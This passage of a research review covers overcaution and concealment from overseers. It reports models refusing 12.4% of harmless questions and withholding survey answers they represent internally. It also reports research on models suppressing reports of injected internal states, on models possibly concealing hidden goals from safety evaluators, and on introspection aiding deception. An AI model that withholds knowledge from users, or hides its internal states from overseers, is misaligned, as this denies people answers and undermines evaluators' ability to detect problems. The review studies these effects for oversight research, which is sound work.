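score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / width of the scale

If the survey average is 3.2, the model is off by 0.3 on a scale 3 points wide, and its score is 0.9.

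On the 29 sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 on average, while freely given answers scored 0.690. The withheld answers also matched the full spread of human opinion more closely. They did better in 19 of the 23 models trained beyond basic text prediction. On the less sensitive questions, withheld answers had no significant advantage, which makes a general measurement flaw less likely.

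One model, OLMo-3-32B, let the researchers follow this through training, because its developers published a copy after each stage.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised training | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled from supervised training onwards, with no loss of accuracy. The original text predictor had failed to answer a fifth of the questions, so the rate of unanswered questions fell before it rose. Steady accuracy on answered questions does not prove that a model still knows the answers to those it refuses, because it might refuse the questions it knows least about. The withheld probabilities are more direct evidence, and across the 26 models they suggest the opposite.

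Zahraei and colleagues also found that asking how an average person from a country would answer, instead of telling the model to imagine being that person, lowered refusals on the sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. They predicted that if the new wording released answers the model already had, the answers it still withheld would be further from the survey data than the ones it gave, and the results matched this prediction.

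### Where the finding stops

The withheld answers have a small advantage of 0.028, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4, or a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The comparison also slightly favours the withheld answers, because an average of probabilities can fall between two whole numbers, as survey averages usually do, while a written answer is normally a whole number. When Zahraei and colleagues used probabilities for both kinds of answer and compared them question by question, the gap was 0.025 (p = 0.025).

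The measurement is also too noisy to show how a model would have answered any single question. In one model, reversing the order of the answer options changed a typical question's score by 0.147, several times the gap. Only averages over many questions are informative, and just 29 of the questions were sensitive.

When three other language models chose a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average gap disappeared. The withheld probabilities were still closer to the full spread of human answers, but by a smaller margin. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that withholding is concentrated in the few subjects that safety training targets directly. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so a new set of targeted questions would test it better.

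Withholding explains only some of the failures, even among the original 29 questions. The researchers classified 11 as cases of withheld knowledge. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but incorrectly, so removing refusals would not help. On the remaining nine, the models rarely withheld knowledge or answered incorrectly.

Three people checked 500 replies that a language model had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27% of them, often after a disclaimer. These mislabelled replies don't explain the result, because the gap grew slightly, to 0.030, when the researchers left out replies that probably contained answers.

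The training may also have erased some knowledge. Differences between countries were visible in the models' early layers but reversed in the late ones, so training could be partly counteracting the knowledge as well as blocking its expression. The researchers did not examine these layers in models before safety training, so they cannot tell whether training caused the reversal. They did show that a refusal signal inside one model controls whether it answers. On 20 test items, changing the signal's strength moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and weakening it let the model give answers it had already represented.

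Safety training doesn't have to make models withhold knowledge. On average, fully trained models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, but GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones. It was also the most accurate model on the sensitive questions.

### Asking a model about its own state

Researchers can check a withheld fact against a survey or a history book. A model's report about its internal state is harder to check, because a model can imitate the way people describe their thoughts without drawing on anything inside itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by putting a known pattern into the model and then asking about it. The test, called concept injection, has four steps:

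1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" into its network in half of the trials.
4. Add the bread pattern to the model's activity, or add nothing, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

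To pass, the model must report that it detects a thought before it mentions the injected concept, and then name that concept correctly. The order matters because a model with an injected bread pattern tends to talk about bread. If it mentioned bread first, it could infer the injection from the odd word in its own reply.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time under the best conditions. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The pattern did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so its effect was not just a general bias toward yes.

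Most trials still failed, and some failures suggest that the model's reply did not reflect everything going on inside it. After an injection of "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected pattern had clearly affected this reply. Lindsey notes that the model could have failed to detect the pattern, or something like an impulse to refuse could have masked the detection.

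Lindsey tested versions of the Claude models trained to avoid refusing. Some passed more often than the standard versions, especially among older models that were reluctant to take part, but others often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. A model that refuses less may therefore report more real injections, more imaginary ones, or both.

### Training creates the ability and masks it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights, detected many more injections when they reduced its internal refusal signal.

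| Gemma 3 27B | Standard | Refusal signal reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

Four other models gave similar results. The standard model's detection rate is low partly because the injections in this comparison were fairly weak. When the injections were twice as strong, it detected about 39% of them.

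The change could have made the model better at sensing injections or merely more willing to report them. A standard calculation from psychology helps to separate the two. It assumes that the evidence for an injection varies along a bell curve, that an injection shifts the curve upwards, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is

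Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

With the refusal signal reduced, the shift is about 1.8. If the standard model had the same sensitivity but a threshold high enough to detect only 10.8% of injections, it would raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 0% that the researchers observed. The results are consistent with a model that has the same evidence in both conditions but a lower threshold for saying yes when the refusal signal is reduced. A similar change in threshold makes a robust image classifier miss a rare class while still ranking the cases correctly.

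Safety training does more than conceal an ability that was already there. Before any such training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Lindsey also found that Claude models trained only to predict text could not tell trials with a thought from trials without one. The later training evidently taught the models to stop reporting thoughts that weren't there.

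Macar and colleagues traced this change to preference training, using published copies of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The model still raised many false alarms after supervised training, but after preference training it raised almost none and could detect some injections. To find out which part of preference training mattered, the researchers retrained the supervised version in several ways.

| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
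|---|---|
| Pairs of preferred and rejected responses | +14.4 points |
| The same method with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| The same method with reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| Preferred responses only | −13.5 |

The ability to detect injections seems to depend on the comparison between good and bad responses. The subject of the training examples hardly mattered, since no one subject was necessary and each was enough on its own to produce at least a slight ability. Nobody set out to teach the model this ability, so it appears to be a by-product.

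The researchers also found part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features in its later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. An injected pattern activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates were much weaker in the version trained only to predict text, but they remained when the researchers reduced the refusal signal. Refusal therefore seems to suppress reports through a partly separate mechanism.

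Training models to deny having thoughts could explain that route. Macar and colleagues found that training models to affirm having internal states also raised detection. This supports the idea that the standard models were withholding something, although this training could also make a model claim states it does not have.

### A signal that fades before the reply

A model may show internal signs of detecting something that its reply doesn't mention. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the start of a conversation, then removed them before asking the model about them. The injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

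The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activity into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in two much larger models, in trials where the models had replied that they detected nothing.

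Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop and did not test any of them:

- Later training may have taught the model that claims of unusual abilities, or of self-awareness, earn low scores.
- The text from which the model first learned may contain few cases of an AI system accurately reporting its internal state, so "yes" is an unlikely continuation.
- The question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

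Gemma often made false claims before safety training, so text prediction alone did not teach it to say no. This counts against the second explanation, at least for that model. The third explanation could account for the document's effect, since the explanation it contains makes the question more familiar. But the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so no single explanation fits every model tested.

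### Noticing something odd

Sceptics accept that some models respond to injections but doubt that this amounts to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an injection also makes the model's overall state unusual. A model could pass the detection part of the test by noticing that its state is unusual, without any information about where the change came from.

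To test this, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but they did not alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could answer "odd prompt", "injection" or "neither", they could not reliably tell an odd prompt from an injection.

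Lederman and Mahowald reached a related conclusion from models' wrong guesses. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Partial access to the injected concept should have produced mistakes related to that concept, so the model apparently detected a disturbance and filled in a common word.

Injections also increased some plainly false claims. Under one setting, the same model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered yes to 16% of absurd questions about injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the layers where this happened least, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain those reports.

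Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more specific information in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In their best condition, it carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which of nine concepts they had injected. The model picked out "programming" almost every time and never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that such a result may show only that traces of the injected pattern persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

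Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its own internal state as such. A simple rule that prints "my activity was altered" whenever the activity exceeds a certain level would detect injections reliably but would not meet that standard. They conclude only that the current tests don't establish introspection, not that models cannot introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive, reporting that leading models have information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks, although this ability does not carry over easily between tasks or models.

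Withholding is a practical concern even if only the weaker claim is true. If an internal change affects a middle layer and the model replies that it noticed nothing, the reply leaves out information that was available inside the model, whether or not that information counts as self-knowledge.

### When a quiet model is mistaken for a safe one

Safety evaluators often look for faint or rare signals, such as one reply in thousands that mentions a hidden aim. Training that makes models less likely to report anything unusual can remove these signals with little effect on average scores. Evaluators may then take the lack of reports as evidence that there is nothing to report.

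The figures from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show how easily this could happen. With no explanatory document, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. An evaluator who sees only the replies would need roughly 40,000 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A hundred answers would usually contain no "yes". An evaluator with access to the model's internal layers would detect the difference much sooner, but outside evaluators often lack that access.

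Penalising a visible warning sign during training can remove the sign without removing the behaviour. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that training models to be honest is also more complicated if another mechanism already suppresses accurate reports.

Making models more willing to report problems would have drawbacks. Suppose something is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, and a model detects it at the rates measured in Gemma. With its refusal signal reduced, the model would catch 64 of the 100 problems but also raise about 720 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. The standard model would catch 11 problems with few or no false alarms. Weakening refusal could also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

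Nobody has shown that these detection rates apply to the problems that worry evaluators most. A model that notices an artificially injected concept may still be unable to report a hidden goal, or may have learned to conceal it. Lindsey points out that better introspection could also help a model deceive people more effectively. Macar and colleagues recommend using self-reports in safety-critical settings as one source of evidence rather than as an authority.

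## Minority preferences and the narrowing of answers

When a model refuses to answer, the user can at least tell that something is missing. But when it answers a question of taste or opinion the same way every time, the user can't see the alternatives from a single reply. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, can narrow a model's answers in this way. Its usual objective is simple enough that we can calculate how strong the effect should be.

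### From comparisons to probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model to suggest a drink, and 60% of raters prefer the answer "coffee" to the answer "tea". Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices:

share preferring A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The difference between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40) = 0.405. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

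average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution is

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that needs no separate reward model, has the same solution.

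With two answers, training multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the model says "coffee" afterwards.

| Starting share of "coffee" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | over 99.9% |

If the two answers start equally likely, the model reproduces the raters' 60–40 split at β = 1 but outputs "coffee" 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Moving from 60% to 98% raises the average reward by 0.16 and the KL divergence by 0.59. The penalty for this move is β times 0.59, which exceeds the reward gain at β = 1 but is only 0.06 at β = 0.1.

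*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a model trained on an 80–20 preference gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 preference between two synonyms makes the model choose the preferred one 98% of the time. These figures describe the end point of training, and a model whose training stops earlier keeps more of its original variety.

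The arithmetic resembles the inflated class odds of robust classifiers. In Dobriban and colleagues' two-class model, robust training raises the odds of the majority class to the power 1/(1 − ε/‖μ‖), so a budget of 90% of ‖μ‖ gives an exponent of 10, the same as β = 0.1 gives in preference training. Robust training sacrifices the rarer class because an attacker can destroy the evidence for it, whereas in preference training the evidence of what people prefer is intact and the exponent comes from the developer's choice of β. Classification also has a correct answer in each case, but on a question of taste the developer may want to preserve the spread of answers itself.

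### Uneven starting models and pooled raters

A large β does not guarantee fair representation either. In the last row of the table, at β = 1, most raters prefer "coffee" but the model rarely gives that answer, because the starting model rarely did. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting model gives one of two answers practically no probability, the trained model does too, whatever people prefer. The bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

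To see how often this might happen, they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and compared the probabilities the starting model gave each answer. One answer in a pair often had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of the imbalance, since every extra word lowers the probability of an exact text. Two texts can also express the same opinion, so a near-zero probability for one text does not mean the model can no longer express that opinion.

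A minority preference can also be lost earlier, when the reward model is trained on pooled ratings from people who want different things. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B just as often. Together they choose A 74% of the time, and the reward model learns that figure, which describes neither group. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives B about once in 35,000 replies.

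Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own reward is at least

d × (1 − s) / 4D

Here s is the group's share of the raters, d measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features the reward model uses to calculate its score. The minimum mismatch grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive, and more data from the same mix of raters does not reduce it.

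They then trained reward models on two groups with different tastes, using GPT-4 to play the raters. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column is the average of the two results, weighted by group size.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
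| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, so training a language model on it would tend to push that model away from the minority's choices. The weighted accuracy is as high as it was with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

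### What the corrections achieve

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, and proved that the best solution then matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, the new objective removed the starting model's influence on grammar as well as on opinion. One small model, OPT-1.3B, began to write gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344.

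A second version applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The method matches the reward model's preferences rather than people's, so it cannot restore minority preferences that the reward model has averaged away.

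Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for staying close to the starting model and one for variety. With the variety weight at 1, the raters' preferences keep their original proportions instead of being raised to the 10th or 100th power. Their models gave more varied answers and solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed several attempts. The best results came from a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality, because too much variety lowered quality.

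MaxMin-RLHF, a method from Chakraborty and colleagues, avoids pooling all raters into a single reward model. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model to improve the result for whichever group of raters is doing worst, much like worst-class training for image classifiers.

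In three tests, GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model by each group's standards. Compared with a single reward trained on equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the win rate for both groups, by 2 to 8 points for one, to between 55.6% and 60%, and by 1 to 2 points for the other. However, each test used only 50 prompts, and the groups were artificial, with preferences distinct enough for the method to sort every rater correctly. Real people may not divide into such distinct groups.

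*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* lists other approaches, such as DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid outputs for the same task.

### How much variety do models lose?

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more alike, whether it answered one prompt repeatedly or many different prompts. More recent work shows that preference training is only one of the causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed versions of the language model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

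| Version | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate reasoning written by two other models, so preference training had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from more sources and lost more variety during preference training. In both versions, answers often still varied in wording but converged in meaning. Reinforcement learning by itself reduced variety only a little, but it used automatic rewards, such as for correct mathematics, rather than human preferences, and the resulting models were much less accurate.

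Training data can also give a model a specific habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Raters also contribute to the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people systematically prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. The formula for the optimum shows why even a slight bias could matter. If raters add a bonus of 0.1 × ln(starting probability) to an answer's reward, and β = 0.1, the bonus squares the starting probabilities. An answer that was three times as likely as another then becomes nine times as likely, even if people consider the two equally good.

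The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from comparing finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of answers on a scale where unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, most metaphors about time compared it to a river.

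Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the headline figures suggest. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison either, and people may also repeat familiar ideas, such as likening time to a river, which they have done since antiquity.

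Jiang and colleagues also did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results cannot show what caused the similarity. Another of their findings is more relevant to minority preferences. They collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers, and reward models agreed less with the average rating when the raters disagreed with one another. Some of that drop is probably statistical, because average ratings vary less among contested answers, which lowers the correlation. Still, a reward model that is least reliable where people disagree is a poor guide to how much weight each side should get.

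### When narrowing is the goal

Much of this narrowing is deliberate. Suppose 5% of raters prefer an answer that explains how to make a poison. A model that matched preferences exactly would give that answer in one of every 20 replies. At β = 0.1, the formula reduces this to about one in six trillion. The same exponent that nearly removes minority opinions from the model's answers also makes its refusals reliable, so lowering the exponent for every prompt would make the model less safe.

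Rare answers can also be mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was among correct answers. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the rest of the loss came from removing errors. It was 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the trained models' stories were more alike, but they beat the original model's more than 97% of the time.

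The same study found one of its largest losses, 78% for the Think version, on questions about contested values, which have no answer key. The measure shows that the answers became more similar, but not which opinions disappeared. Such a loss is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble, and that further training can correct both too little and too much variety.

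### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

A narrow default matters less if users can still get the other answers by asking. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the most effective rewordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were impossible to classify.

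Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. Both methods rely on the model's ability to list answers it seldom gives unprompted. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines this gap between the answers a model can list and those it usually gives. One of its test prompts tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target, and asks it to do better.

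These results suggest that models mostly retain the alternatives but don't use them, much as some models still represent the survey answers they refuse to give. But one-sided training can make the alternatives hard to elicit. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to make everyday decisions that favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. With more training, they chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite point of view.

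When the researchers asked which of two answers fitted the opposing view, the models usually chose the wrong one, so their failure to follow that view was mostly not a refusal. But a small amount of extra training on such questions raised Llama-3.1's ability to follow the opposing view from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while its default answers stayed largely the same. This quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost the underlying knowledge, although the extra questions closely resembled the test. Commercial models learn from many mixed signals, so they should lose less of this ability than models trained entirely on one side.

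Dierking and colleagues propose penalizing a model when the mix of viewpoints in its answers strays from a chosen target. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each viewpoint appears and leaves the choice of answers within each viewpoint unchanged. A developer could set a target for questions about culture and none for questions about poisons. In preliminary tests in two settings, the penalty moved the mix closer to its target, but someone still has to decide what the target should be.

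### Telling noise from a minority view

Slocum and colleagues point out that some overweighting of the majority can help, because it works like a majority vote among careless raters. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Whether overweighting helps depends on how much of the disagreement is error, and researchers cannot determine that from the usual data.

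When raters split 70–30 between two answers, every rater may be unsure and pick the first answer 70% of the time, or 70% of raters may always prefer the first answer and 30% always prefer the second. The reward model receives the same shares in both cases, so training produces the same language model. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because unsure raters would repeat their choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters with settled views would repeat it every time.

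A second test uses people's choices on related questions. If those who prefer the less popular answer to one question also tend to agree with one another on others, a reward model trained on that group should predict its members' new choices better than a model trained on everyone's. If the minority choices were only random errors, the group's model would have no such advantage. For open-ended writing, researchers would need people's answers to the same prompts and would have to make sure that people wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt to collect such answers because they suspected that language models had produced most of the submissions.

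People can consistently hold views that are harmful or false. Repeated ratings would show that the 5% who want the poison recipe really do want it, but that is not a reason to give it to them. Repeated ratings would also identify the people whose harmless preferences are treated as mistakes under a single reward.
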